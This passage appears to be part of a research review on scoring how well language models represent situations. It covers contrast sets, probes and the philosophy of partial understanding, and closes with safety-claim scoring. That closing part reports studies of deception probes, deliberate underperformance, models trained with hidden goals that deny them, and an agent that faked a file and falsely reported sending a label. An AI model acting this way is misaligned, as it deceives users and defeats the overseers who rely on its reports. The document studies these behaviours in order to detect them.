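Researchers can also build a test set that makes one kind of failure easier to see. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits to test examples from ten language datasets, usually in ways that changed the right answer. One edit changed "once she was picked" as an astronaut to "before she was picked", which reversed the order of two events.

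The altered versions of one example form a contrast set. A model gets credit for contrast consistency only if it gets the original and every altered version right. This applies strict scoring to a group of similar texts, much like the group score for image and caption pairs.

The models, which were at or near the state of the art in 2020, did worse on the altered versions of all ten datasets. Scores fell most on DROP, which asks questions about numbers and events in a paragraph. F1 fell from 79.9 to 54.2, and consistency was 39.0%. The researchers also tested themselves on four of the datasets, and their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, so greater difficulty explains little of the models' decline on those four.

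Comparing consistency with the product rule helps show what kind of failure occurred. The table gives percentages for four datasets with one altered version per original. The comparison is approximate because the original scores may cover more examples than the pairs do.

| Dataset | Original | Altered | Both right, if independent | Both right, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 79.0 | 77.8 |
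| PERSPECTRUM (arguments for and against) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 77.4 | 78.8 |
| ROPES (cause and effect) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 15.5 | 17.6 |
| UD English (sentence structure) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 29.8 | 17.3 |

The first three models' results are close to what independence would predict, but the last model's are well below it. That model has to decide whether a phrase belongs with a verb or a noun. In "demanded talks with local US commanders" the phrase belongs with "talks", and in "demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs with "demanded". Gardner and colleagues conclude that the model almost never changes its choice when the phrase changes, so it usually gets one sentence of the pair right and the other wrong. Its average of about 55% over both versions would look like moderate skill.

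Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGWORLD*, apply the same idea to conversations about where people have put things. They altered the conversations in seven ways, such as changing the reply to a question about whether Noah left oranges in the garage from "he didn't" to "he did", and then asked yes-or-no questions. Robust accuracy requires a right answer for the original conversation and all its altered versions. On the hand-written part of the test, GPT-3.5 scored 71.4% on the originals, 70.9% on the altered versions and 42.9% on robust accuracy.

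The figures support a weaker conclusion than Vashistha and colleagues' claim that models' representations of a conversation are brittle. GPT-3.5 was about as accurate on altered conversations as on originals, and it did no worse when the alteration changed the right answer (71.9%) than when it didn't (69.2%). The published percentages fit 98 originals with about four altered versions each. If errors were independent, robust accuracy would be only about 18%, so the errors must cluster in particular conversations. Some conversations seem to have been hard for GPT-3.5 in every version, which is different from failing to account for a change.

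Splitting the results by correct answer shows a clearer failure. GPT-3.5 was right 93.7% of the time when the answer was no and 52.7% when it was yes. For the smallest Llama 3.2 model, the figures were 96.0% and 10.8%, so its overall accuracy of about 49% came from nearly always answering no. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and most are small, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

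### Testing abilities and components separately

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method that starts from a list of abilities, such as handling negation or the order of events, rather than from existing examples as contrast sets do. For each ability, testers use templates to write many simple cases with known answers. They also change inputs in ways that should not affect the output, such as replacing one place name with another, and in ways that should shift it in a known direction.

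One of the models, a version of BERT, had an F1 of 93.2 on SQuAD, a standard reading test, but it often failed tests of abilities needed to track a situation. It failed 41.5% of cases in which two people had the same job and one then changed jobs, 82.9% of questions about who did something first or last, and every question that depended on "the former" or "the latter".

Even a score for one ability can hide failures on particular kinds of sentence. BERT and RoBERTa, two models used to judge whether a text is positive or negative, correctly classified 91.5% and 93.9% of the film-review sentences that contained a negation. But BERT failed 84.8% of simple cases such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." RoBERTa failed only 7.2% of those, but 30.2% of cases in which neutral words separated the negation from the word it applied to.

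Ribeiro and colleagues also gave 18 people two hours to look for faults in a model. Those without help found 2.2 serious faults on average, those with a list of abilities found 5.5, and those who also had templates found 6.2. The averages are rough because each group had only six people, but most of the gain seems to come from the list.

*World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores the components of a simulated world separately. A language model reads a story in instalments and simulates its events using software tools. One score measures how much of the required content the model produces, and another measures whether the events have the right causes, order and timing. For example, a gate may end up open although nobody gave the guard the courier's card needed to open it.

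The best of the eight models, Qwen 3.8 Max, scored 0.81 for content and 0.74 for the links between events. The others scored between 0.69 and 0.75 for content and between 0.51 and 0.63 for links. Chen and colleagues report that causal links were the weakest component for every model. This was true in the hardest of three tiers, where models start with only a map, and the average pass rate for causal links fell from 0.68 in the easiest tier to 0.36 there. In the middle tier, however, seven of the eight models did worst at building the rules for what things in the world can do. (A language model judges which events took place, so its mistakes affect both scores.)

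Some of the benchmark's own averages hide large differences as well. Qwen 3.8 Max scored 0.41 for predicting how a world evolves without feedback. That is the average of 0.67 when it had explicit rules and 0.15 when it had only general descriptions.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that 61.2% define what they measure as a combination of several abilities. They recommend measuring each ability separately and analysing the errors. Partial credit would do neither, and only 20.9% of the benchmarks used it, compared with 81.3% that used exact match for at least some items.

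Even a separate score may not measure what its name suggests. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on benchmarks for the same safety concept often correlated only weakly. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

### Small groups and chance failures

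Splitting results into small groups makes the estimates noisy. The hip-fracture model found about 34 of the 38 subtle fractures, and a 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from roughly 0.76 to 0.96. The shortfall from 0.981 is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

Smaller failures take more stories to detect. Five stories with a double move are enough to detect a complete failure, because a model that follows 95% of double moves would fail all five only about three times in ten million. Telling 85% from 95% takes roughly 50 to 80 such stories. If one story in twenty has a double move, the whole test set needs 1,000 to 1,600 stories.

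Another objection is that if the results are split into enough groups, some group will fail by chance. With 20 independent groups and the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one looks weak even if the model is equally good at all of them. A researcher who can require, exclude or ignore each of ten yes-or-no features can define 59,048 groups.

Burnell and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend large, varied test sets, corrections for multiple comparisons and, where possible, choosing the features in advance. Gardner and colleagues advise labelling each alteration when making it. Choosing groups in advance keeps the number of tests small, but it would have missed the chest drains unless somebody already suspected them.

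*SubROC* (2025) describes a way to search freely and still limit false alarms. It looks for weak groups in one part of the data and tests them on the other, comparing each with 1,000 random groups of the same size and class balance. It then applies the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it reports, even when groups overlap. The correction is strict, requiring a p-value below about 0.0007 for a single group out of 20 to pass. Splitting the data also makes small groups smaller, and *Adaptive sample splitting for randomization tests* (2025) warns that tests on small subgroups may lack the power to detect real effects. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of benchmark designers used any uncertainty estimate or statistical test, so few face this trade-off.

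Publishing results for every test item would let other researchers check groups the original team never considered. Burnell and colleagues ask for this, and cite an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) presents OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Desai and colleagues have also released their item-level results. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) automates part of the search for areas where a model does badly, using concepts extracted from the model's activations.

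Anyone with the text and score of each story could count the moves and discover the failure on double moves, even if nobody had labelled those stories. But the more people search the same data, the more apparent weaknesses they will find by chance, so a suspected weakness needs a test on new data. A researcher can easily test double moves by writing 100 new stories with two moves and 100 of the same length with one.

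## Whether representing a situation comes in degrees

In the Ana and Ben example, Model B puts Ana in the garage instead of the kitchen and gets everything else right. One can describe it as representing the situation with one mistake, or as representing a different situation. If the second description is correct, whole-state exact match is the only score that measures whether a model represents a situation. The argument for it has three premises:

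1. A situation is a complete specification of the properties and relations of every entity.
2. To represent a situation is to represent that specification and no other.
3. A model with one fact wrong represents a different specification.
4. Therefore, the model does not represent the situation.

On this view, a model either represents a situation or doesn't, and partial credit measures only how close it came. Vafa and colleagues' requirement for recovering an automaton is strict in the same way.

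### Being wrong about something

A map of Paris that shows a demolished bridge is still a map of Paris. If the error made it a map of another city, it would not be wrong about Paris. Similarly, Model B is mistaken about Ana only because its answer is about the Ana in the text. Two representations can depict the same thing differently, but the argument treats them as being about different things.

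Theories of representation generally have to allow for error. Harding's criteria, which Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) discuss in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, require that activations could in principle misrepresent the property they encode. According to Chalmers (2025) in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, most theories determine what an internal state represents by the information it carries (what it correlates with under relevant conditions) or by its use (what later processing and behaviour it drives). Neither has to be perfect, so a state can represent Ana's location even if it is sometimes wrong.

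However, the map reply shows only that a representation can contain one error and still be about its situation, not how many errors it can contain. The baseline that always answers "nothing has changed" is in effect an outdated map, and it gives exactly Model B's answer, so being about a situation is an easy standard to meet.

A defender of the argument could also say that "represent" means "represent correctly", just as "solve" means "solve correctly". The conclusion then follows, but only by definition, and we would still need another word for what Model B does.

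### Open facts and unlisted facts

Texts often leave facts open, so the correct representation of a text may be an information state, the set of all situations consistent with the text, rather than a single situation. If a text establishes only that one of three boxes is empty, a model that settles on box 1 has gone beyond the text. The strict standard can require the model to match the information state exactly. This is harder than matching a single situation, because three boxes that can each be full or empty allow 8 situations but 255 information states, each containing at least one situation.

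The strict verdict also depends on which facts the experimenter counts as the "complete" state. Model B gets the whole state right if the list covers only who holds what, and Model A does if it covers only who is where. Adding or removing a fact can therefore reverse the verdict without any change in the model.

An experimenter also can't solve this by listing everything the system believes. Chalmers notes that if a system believes $p$, it arguably also believes "$p$ or $q$" for every $q$, so a full list of its beliefs would be infinite. As one remedy, Chalmers suggests listing only the most significant beliefs. Someone then has to decide which beliefs are significant, so even an all-or-nothing verdict depends partly on what the list is for.

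### Degrees of understanding

The best case for a graded view comes from philosophers who study understanding. In *Understanding Phenomena*, Kelp (2015) argues that people understand something maximally if they know everything there is to know about it and their knowledge is fully connected, and that the closer they come to this, the better they understand it.

Kelp thinks many philosophers make a basic mistake by starting instead with the minimum that counts as understanding, and that they tend to set it too high as a result. The argument for exact match seems mistaken in the same way. Getting every fact right describes perfect representation well, but it is too much to require for representing a situation at all.

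Scattered right answers count for little when the facts must also be connected. Suppose someone knows that a sample turned blue litmus paper red, that only acids do this, that the sample is an acid, and that the paper turned red because of that. We would ordinarily say that this person understands what happened. But if they heard each fact from a different source in a different language and have not yet put them together, Kelp says that they understand little or nothing, and that more facts learned the same way would hardly help. They also need to base their belief that the sample is an acid on the other facts.

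For a language model, the equivalent would be answering that the key is in the kitchen because Ana has it and she is there. An experimenter could test this by changing Ana's location to the garage, in the text or in the model's activations, and checking whether the model then places the key there too. A score that only compares predicted facts with true ones does not measure this.

Kelp also argues that luck does not improve understanding. Someone who made up a story that Indian elephants descend from pygmy elephants on the sea floor would not understand elephants any better if the story happened to be true. This is a good reason to subtract the score of a trivial baseline, whose right answers are lucky in much the same sense.

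But the account gives no way to measure the distance from maximal understanding. Per-fact accuracy, the Jaccard index and per-entity exact match each measure it in some way, and they give Model B three different scores. *Explicating objectual understanding* divides the scale further into how well people can use a theory, how well it fits the facts and how justified they are in relying on it. With several scales, there may be no answer to which of two models represents a situation better.

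Elgin (2007), in *Understanding and The Facts*, defends tolerance of error more directly, arguing that science would fail a test that required every claim to be true. The gas law $PV = nRT$, an example from Elgin's *Replies* (2020), is not strictly true of real gases. Elgin calls such claims felicitous falsehoods, because they depart from the truth in ways that don't matter for the purpose. Elgin does not think truth comes in degrees, and counts a partly true claim as false. Elgin disagrees with the strict view about whether a false description can be good enough.

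Leaving things out can help. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, Elgin (2022) argues that scientific models ought to neglect some features, because too much information hides patterns. In *Better understanding through falsehood*, Rancourt (2014) goes further and argues that people can come to understand something better while their beliefs become less accurate overall. If he is right, a language model's per-fact accuracy can fall while its representation of a situation improves. For example, a model that loses track of three pieces of furniture but starts to follow the key scores lower, but may represent the story better.

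This defence only partly applies to probes. Scientists know that their models are inaccurate and use them where the inaccuracy doesn't matter. But someone reading 20 facts decoded by a probe, 19 of them correct, usually doesn't know which one is wrong.

Useful falsehoods also can't always be used together. In Elgin's example, physicists can treat an atomic nucleus as a liquid drop for some purposes and as having a rigid shell for others, but hardly as both at once. Similarly, the separate best guesses about the three boxes cannot all be true.

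### Four conditions for belief-like representations

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that make a representation in a language model belief-like. They had general facts in mind, such as whether Paris is in France, but the conditions also apply to facts about a situation. The last column gives a score that could test each condition.

| Condition | What it requires | Possible score for situations |
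|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded facts are mostly true where we would expect the model to know them | Jaccard index or F1, minus a trivial baseline |
| Coherence | The decoded facts are consistent, survive rephrasing and extend to "and", "or" and "not" | Share of texts whose decoded facts could all be true together; agreement across paraphrases |
| Uniformity | One decoding method works across different subjects | Lowest score on any kind of fact, using a probe trained on other kinds |
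| Use | The model relies on the representation to produce its output | Share of answers that change as they should when an experimenter edits a fact |

Accuracy alone is not enough, because other properties can coincide with truth in the test data. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that seemed to detect whether a sentence was true. On common facts, accuracy dropped from over 80% to 40–60% when they added negated sentences, even if the probes had seen other negated sentences in training. A probe for in(key, chest) could fail in the same way if it had learned only whether a text mentions the key and the chest together.

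Researchers can test coherence without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model should treat "even" and "odd" as exclusive and give them probabilities that add up to 1. However, a model can be coherent and still represent a situation wrongly in every respect. Coherence scores can also penalize a model that is rightly uncertain, as with the three boxes, so checking the probabilities is better where a probe supplies them.

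Uniformity is the most debatable condition. Herrmann and Levinstein call it pragmatic because it lets researchers decode facts in areas where they don't already know the answers. They cite some weak evidence that current models lack it. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction in a model's activations that encodes truth can differ between positive and negative statements about cities. But a failure of uniformity may be the researchers' fault. For example, the Othello probes did badly until Nanda and colleagues changed the labels.

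To test whether a model uses what it represents, an experimenter could edit the activations so that the model treats "umbrellas keep people dry" as false, then ask it what to take out in the rain. If the model now recommends a newspaper, it was probably relying on that fact. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that such tests are generally difficult, because what a model should do with a fact depends on its aims. A model that is trying to deceive also does better with true beliefs, but its output will differ from an honest model's. Questions about who has the key are simpler, since it is usually obvious how the answer should change.

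A model could score well on accuracy even if its right answers were unconnected, but editing one fact would then not change the answers that should depend on it. So the extra requirement on a graded view is mostly that coherence and use be combined. Stories arguably need a further condition, because the facts keep changing. When Ana walks to the garage, a model should update her location and the key's, but not Ben's. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss stability over time but leave open whether to require it.

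### Coherence of truth probes

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025) measured coherence directly in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. They gave models a premise (for example, that December falls in New York's winter) followed by a hypothesis (that New York's days are shortest in December). A truth probe then gave the probability that the hypothesis was true. A relevant premise should change this probability, but an unrelated premise or one with scrambled letters should not.

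The table shows logistic-regression probes of Llama2-7b, each at the layer where the errors were lowest overall. The last two columns give the effect of an irrelevant premise divided by the effect of the relevant one, so the ideal is 0.

| Texts | Probe's training | Accuracy | Scrambled premise | Unrelated premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science | Hypotheses only | 92% | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| School science | With premises | 95% | 0.43 | 0.56 |
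| Picture descriptions | Hypotheses only | 75% | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Picture descriptions | With premises | 95% | 0.38 | 0.48 |

Even the probes with 95% accuracy responded to random letters about 40% as strongly as to relevant information. The two probes for school science differ by only 3 points in accuracy, but scrambled text affects one twice as much as the other, so accuracy would be a poor way to choose between them.

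Negated premises also had odd effects. With the better science probe, the average probability of a hypothesis that follows from its premise was 0.49 without the premise, 0.91 with it, and 0.60 when the text said the premise was incorrect. These averages fit neither a model that relies on what the text says about the premise nor one that ignores it and evaluates the premise independently. In the first case, the probability should not rise when the text calls the premise incorrect, and in the second, it should rise equally for both versions.

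The results on whether models use these representations were more encouraging. When the researchers shifted a premise's activations toward "false" in Llama2-13b, the probabilities of related hypotheses changed in the right direction, but by at most about ten percentage points.

Schouten and colleagues conclude that current truth probes do not justify attributing beliefs to language models. They acknowledge that the fault could be in the probes or the models, but several kinds of probe showed the same weakness, and irrelevant text also affects models' answers. The models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are better evidence about this way of probing than about current systems. On a graded view, the results are also compatible with a weaker conclusion, since relevant premises had about twice the effect of irrelevant ones when the probes were trained with premises.

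### Logging what a model believes

Decoding a list of facts is part of a larger programme that Chalmers calls propositional interpretability, which aims to explain an AI system by its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that the key is in the chest or wanting it to be there. The long-term goal is a "thought log" that records a system's most important attitudes over time. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough, because "kill" and "humans" are active both in a plan to kill humans and in a rule against it.

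Chalmers discusses the probes of Li and colleagues and of Feng and colleagues as partial steps. Most such probes cover only propositions that researchers chose in advance, and training them requires situations whose facts are known. They also work better for beliefs than for goals, so a log based on them could accurately record where the key is but omit what the model intends to do with it.

Some critics say that language models are too unreliable to have beliefs. Chalmers replies that this depends on the pattern of errors. If a model consistently gives the same answer, it plausibly has a belief, even if the answer is wrong. If its answer changes with the wording of the question, it may have no stable belief. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls this condition "in-between believing" when it occurs in people.

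Per-fact accuracy doesn't distinguish a stable false belief from no belief. Suppose two models each answer ten differently worded questions about the key's location in each of many stories. One answers all ten correctly for half of the stories and gives the same wrong location every time for the rest. The other gives five right answers and five wrong ones for every story. Both score 50%, but only the first seems to have definite beliefs about where the key is. Reporting agreement across wordings separately from accuracy would reveal the difference.

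### What readers represent

People's representations of stories are partial too. Psychologists use the term "situation model" for a reader's mental representation of the events a text describes, rather than its words. *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (Zwaan and Radvansky, 1998) reviews the evidence for these models. In one experiment, people heard that three turtles rested on a log and a fish swam beneath them. Later, many wrongly thought they had heard that the fish swam beneath "it", the log. They rarely made this mistake if the turtles had rested beside the log, because a fish beneath the turtles would then not be beneath the log. They had evidently remembered the layout but not the exact wording.

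Readers track some parts of a situation more closely than others. *The Construction of Situation Models in Narrative Comprehension* proposes that they connect events along five dimensions: time, space, protagonist, causality and intention. To represent a situation, readers also need more than links between neighbouring sentences. Zwaan and Radvansky quote a text in which each sentence connects to the one before, but the sentences together don't describe one situation. It begins with two Danish fishmongers fighting and moves on to a cousin in prison, a lost bathing cap and a double-parked car.

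Even readers who know a subject well recall only part of a text. In a study of a text about a football match, third-grade children who knew the game recalled 54% of the ideas and seventh-graders who didn't recalled 42%. (Recall probably understates what they represented while reading.)

Readers also get facts wrong without noticing. In *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001) showed students sentences such as "While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods." Most readers at first think Bill hunted the deer, then have to revise this when they reach "ran". The researchers asked whether Bill hunted the deer and counted "yes" as wrong. In the control sentences, Bill hunted a pheasant.

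| Presentation | Wrong "yes", misleading sentence | Wrong "yes", control |
|---|---|---|
| One word at a time | 47.6% | 26.2% |
| Whole sentence, at the reader's own pace | 36.1% | 13.5% |

Students who wrongly said yes to the misleading sentences were about as confident as those who correctly said no, with average ratings above 3 on a scale from 1 to 4. Christianson and colleagues conclude that readers often settle for a "good enough" representation, which combines part of their first interpretation with part of the corrected one.

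Strictly, though, the sentence doesn't say what Bill hunted, so "unknown" would be a better label than "no", and some students may have made a reasonable guess. When the deer was pacing in a zoo, wrong answers were less common, at 21.2% for people who read at their own speed, but still more common than in the control. Other researchers also criticised the yes-or-no questions, so Patson, Darowski and colleagues (2009), in *Lingering Misinterpretations in Garden-Path Sentences*, asked people to paraphrase the sentences and found that the misreadings persisted.

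If representing a situation at all required an exact match, people would rarely do it. At the 13.5% error rate for the easier control sentences, a reader would answer all 20 of 20 such questions correctly only about 5% of the time, assuming independent errors. Psychologists introduced situation models to explain what readers remember and confuse, and the concept would be useless for that purpose if readers hardly ever had such models.

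A defender of strict scoring can reply that human performance doesn't have to set the standard. People make mistakes in long division, but we expect a calculator to get every digit right because of what we use it for. This is a good reason to require an exact match for some tasks. But a model that gets one fact wrong may still represent the situation, just as a calculator that gets one digit wrong may still be doing arithmetic.

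### Whether the purpose sets a threshold

Even if representing comes in degrees, there may be a point at which it is correct to say simply that a model represents the situation. Kelp argues that context sets this point for understanding. On this view, saying that somebody understands a subject means that they know enough about it to succeed at the relevant task, given any other skills the task requires. A child may understand the geography of Scotland by the standards of a primary-school exam but not by those of a committee hiring a professor. *Explicating objectual understanding* also makes the threshold depend on context.

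This works fairly well for Ana and Ben, but the threshold can't be a single number, because the purpose has to determine which facts must be right as well as how many. Only Model B is good enough for finding out who has the torch, and only Model A is good enough for finding Ana. Neither is good enough for finding the room with the key in it, because Model B has the right person holding the key but in the wrong room, and Model A has the wrong person holding it. A rule that accepted any model with a per-fact accuracy above 0.7 would pass Model B for all three tasks, although it is good enough only for the first.

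One objection is that this makes the verdict too easy to change. A developer who chose an easy task could truthfully say that a model represents its situation, while a critic who chose a harder one could truthfully deny it. Kelp can answer that the two agree about how much the model gets right and disagree only about how much is enough. That answer works only if the degree to which the model represents its situation does not depend on anyone's purpose. Kelp also leaves open whether there is a fixed minimum below which nobody understands anything.

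Herrmann and Levinstein set no threshold, but they make the scale depend partly on what is useful to researchers. They expect uniformity to become easier to satisfy as decoding methods improve. A better probe could therefore make a representation more belief-like without any change in the model. Anyone who thinks that representing a situation depends only on the model will reject this and will want to count only accuracy, coherence and use.

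Chalmers suspects that such disputes are partly verbal, because there are several notions close to "belief" and a system may satisfy only some of them. That would explain why people who agree on every score can still disagree about whether a model represents a situation. It would not settle whether the model will answer correctly when asked where the key is.

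## Which score a safety claim needs

Someone deciding whether to deploy a model can ask which scoring error would be dangerous, without settling what "represents" means. A score that is too low is dangerous if the safety claim depends on the model being weak, and one that is too high is dangerous if the claim depends on the model being reliable. Strict scoring errs low and partial credit errs high, so neither is the cautious choice for every claim.

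| Claim | Dangerous error | Score that guards against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do this | Understating its ability | Partial credit, and success in at least one of many attempts |
| The model reliably grasps its situation | Overstating its reliability | Exact match on the relevant facts, in every one of several trials |
| A monitor can read what the model takes to be true | Missing a falsehood that matters | Detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, under changed conditions |
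| The model has some internal model of the world | Mistaking a lucky default for tracking | Per-fact score compared with trivial baselines |

### Claims that a model cannot do something

Suppose a harmful task has 20 steps and a model gets each step right 80% of the time. By the product rule, only about 1.2% of its attempts succeed. If a developer ran 30 attempts and counted only complete successes, they would probably see none and might conclude that the model can't do the task. The score per step would show that the model fails only four steps on average, which a person with some skill might be able to complete. The developer could also use this score to see the ability developing before a slightly better model seemed to acquire it suddenly.

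Scoring a single attempt understates the danger further, because a person who wants the task done can try again. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. At 1.2% per attempt, 100 attempts give at least one success about 69% of the time. Repeated attempts matter most when failure has few consequences and the person can tell which attempt worked.

One objection is that partial credit makes almost any capable model look dangerous, since many steps of a harmful task are ordinary ones, such as writing an email. Scoring the steps separately avoids this problem. A model's success rate on the whole task can't exceed its success rate on the hardest step, so a developer can argue that a model can't do the task by showing that it never gets one essential step right, even with help on all the others. The argument fails if somebody else can do that step.

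No way of scoring helps if the model fails on purpose. Probes for deliberate underperformance exist, but they are weak on at least some models. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a generic deception probe on Gemma 2 9B. Its AUC (the ranking measure also used for the X-ray models) for detecting deliberate underperformance was 0.518, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The best of their more specialised probes reached 0.657, but they chose it after seeing the results.

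### Claims that a model reliably grasps its situation

A safety claim should be scored by exact match, but only over the facts that the model's task depends on. Partial credit is risky here because a model can get most facts right and still be wrong about the one it acts on. For example, an agent that issues refunds must have the right customer, order and amount, but it doesn't need to remember the weather the customer mentioned.

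One correct answer is also not enough. *τ-bench* (2024), a test in which agents handle customer-service requests, introduced pass^k, the chance that all $k$ attempts at the same task succeed. If $c$ of $n$ attempts at a task succeeded, the unbiased estimate, which *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) writes out, is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

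averaged over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts has an estimated pass^4 of 70/210, or 0.33. Simply raising 0.8 to the fourth power would give 0.41, which is too high on average when the 0.8 is itself an estimate.

pass^k applies the product rule to attempts instead of facts, so clustering matters here too. Suppose two agents both succeed 80% of the time. One always succeeds on four tasks in five and always fails on the fifth, so its pass^4 is 0.80. The other succeeds 80% of the time on every task, so its pass^4 is 0.41. The first agent is more predictable, but its failures could all be of one dangerous kind, which pass^k doesn't show.

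In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, five times per task. They measured each model's consistency by averaging $(2p-1)^2$ over all tasks, where $p$ is the share of attempts at a task that succeeded. A model that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1 on it, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Consistency was low for all the models and improved little over two years, although accuracy rose a great deal. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models also did worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions.

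A model that always fails gets a perfect consistency score, so the score means little without the success rate. With only five attempts per task, the score is also biased upward. A model with an even chance of success on every attempt would average 0.2 instead of 0, because its share of successes in five attempts varies by luck.

Even a strict score can miss a harmful action. In *T1-Bench* (2026), a conversation passes only if the agent makes every required tool call with every required parameter and all the expected outputs match. As defined, these conditions check for omissions but don't directly penalise an unnecessary extra call, which could be harmful.

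A task score can also reward an agent for misleading its user. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which agents had to forward a return label that turned out to be unreadable. One agent told the user the label was unreadable. Another wrote its own text file, sent it under the original filename and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent got the higher score for task completion. If the claim is that users can rely on an agent's reports, the grader has to check, among other facts, whether the label was sent.

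### Claims that a monitor can read what a model takes to be true

For a monitor that reads activations, the useful score is the share of deceptive cases it catches when its false-alarm rate is fixed at a level people can deal with. Somebody has to choose the threshold at which the monitor raises an alarm, but AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that would produce too many false alarms to be usable. Accuracy can also hide an unmanageable number of false alarms. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes for deceptive arguments were no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70–80% accurate on models above 7 billion, and over 90% accurate on reasoning models. Suppose one statement in a thousand is deceptive, and a probe correctly classifies 90% of deceptive statements and 90% of honest ones. It would raise about 110 false alarms for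 every deceptive statement it caught.

The difference is large in practice. Zhang and colleagues trained probes to detect false reports by agents. The probe for outright false claims had an AUC of 0.979, close to the maximum of 1.

| False alarms per honest turn | False claims caught | Honest runs with an alarm, if alarms are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 15% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 28% |
| 5% | 100% | 56% |

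The last column is a calculation from the product rule, using the benchmark's average of 16 turns per run. Zhang and colleagues counted detections per run but false alarms per turn, which makes the probe look better than counting both per run would. To catch every false claim, the probe might have to flag more than half of the honest runs. The test also had only 37 runs with false claims, and the 18.9% is seven of them.

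This result has another weakness as evidence of what a model takes to be true. The agents in the test were Gemini models, whose activations outsiders can't read, so the researchers fed the transcripts to a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that. The probe may detect that a report conflicts with the transcript, but it can't show what Gemini represented when it wrote the report.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, address this by probing the model that makes the statement. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts in which one can tell from the text whether the last statement is false. They then tested them on agents secretly pursuing a second task in simulated workplaces. The best probes had an AUC of 98.7%, only a point above the best monitor that read the agents' actions as text. At a 1% false-alarm rate the gap was much wider. For the largest Qwen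 agent, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps than a text monitor did. (The researchers set each threshold on the same episodes they tested, so the false-alarm rate could be higher on new ones.)

Another test used falsehoods that nobody could detect from the text. A model was trained to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny having this goal, but it behaved normally with free-tier customers. At a 2% false-alarm rate, a probe caught 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of the same denials to free-tier customers, which is no better than chance. The AUC for the free tier was still 75%, so anyone who looked only at the AUC would think the probe could still be of some use in detecting the goal.

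Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that with free-tier customers the model takes on a persona that "believes" it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe correctly read what the model took to be true then, but a safety claim that the model has no hidden goal would still be wrong. Another of their models was trained to deliberately do badly at mathematics and deny it. The AUC for that model was 63%, but rose to 93% when the context included an example of the behaviour. In both cases, what a probe can detect depends on what the context has activated. A test for hidden goals therefore has to cover the conditions under which the goal operates, and the tester may not know them.

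Across eight models with hidden goals, the probes also scored about the same as a simple baseline. The most expressive probe had a median AUC of 90.8%. The baseline, which asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no", had 91.3%.

Results depend heavily on how closely the training data match the test data. Natarajan and colleagues found that probes trained and tested on the same kind of deception had an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. Their generic probe averaged 0.689. On a dataset in which models lie under pressure about facts they know, it scored 0.374, so it tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A developer who reported only the results for matched training and test data would greatly overstate how well a probe would detect a new kind of lie.

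### Whether a model knows it is being tested

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use, matters to nearly every safety test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for it in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. At the best layer, a linear probe separated test prompts from real conversations with an AUC above 0.7 in every model. Yet in at least 93.9% of answers, the models gave no sign of having noticed a test. Across prompts, the correlation between the probe's score and what the model wrote stayed below 0.19, and for four of the six models a random direction in the activations did at least as well. If the probe is right, reading a model's answers is therefore a poor way to find out whether it has registered a test.

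The probe may be wrong, though, because most test prompts look like tests, with numbered options or a fixed layout, and a probe can learn to recognise the layout. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B in the usual way, then rewrote ordinary user requests in a benchmark format. The probe classified 94.5% of these requests as tests, but none of a set of conversational test prompts. Training the probe on examples in which format and purpose varied separately reduced its errors on the rewritten requests to 7.2%, and it then recognised all the conversational tests.

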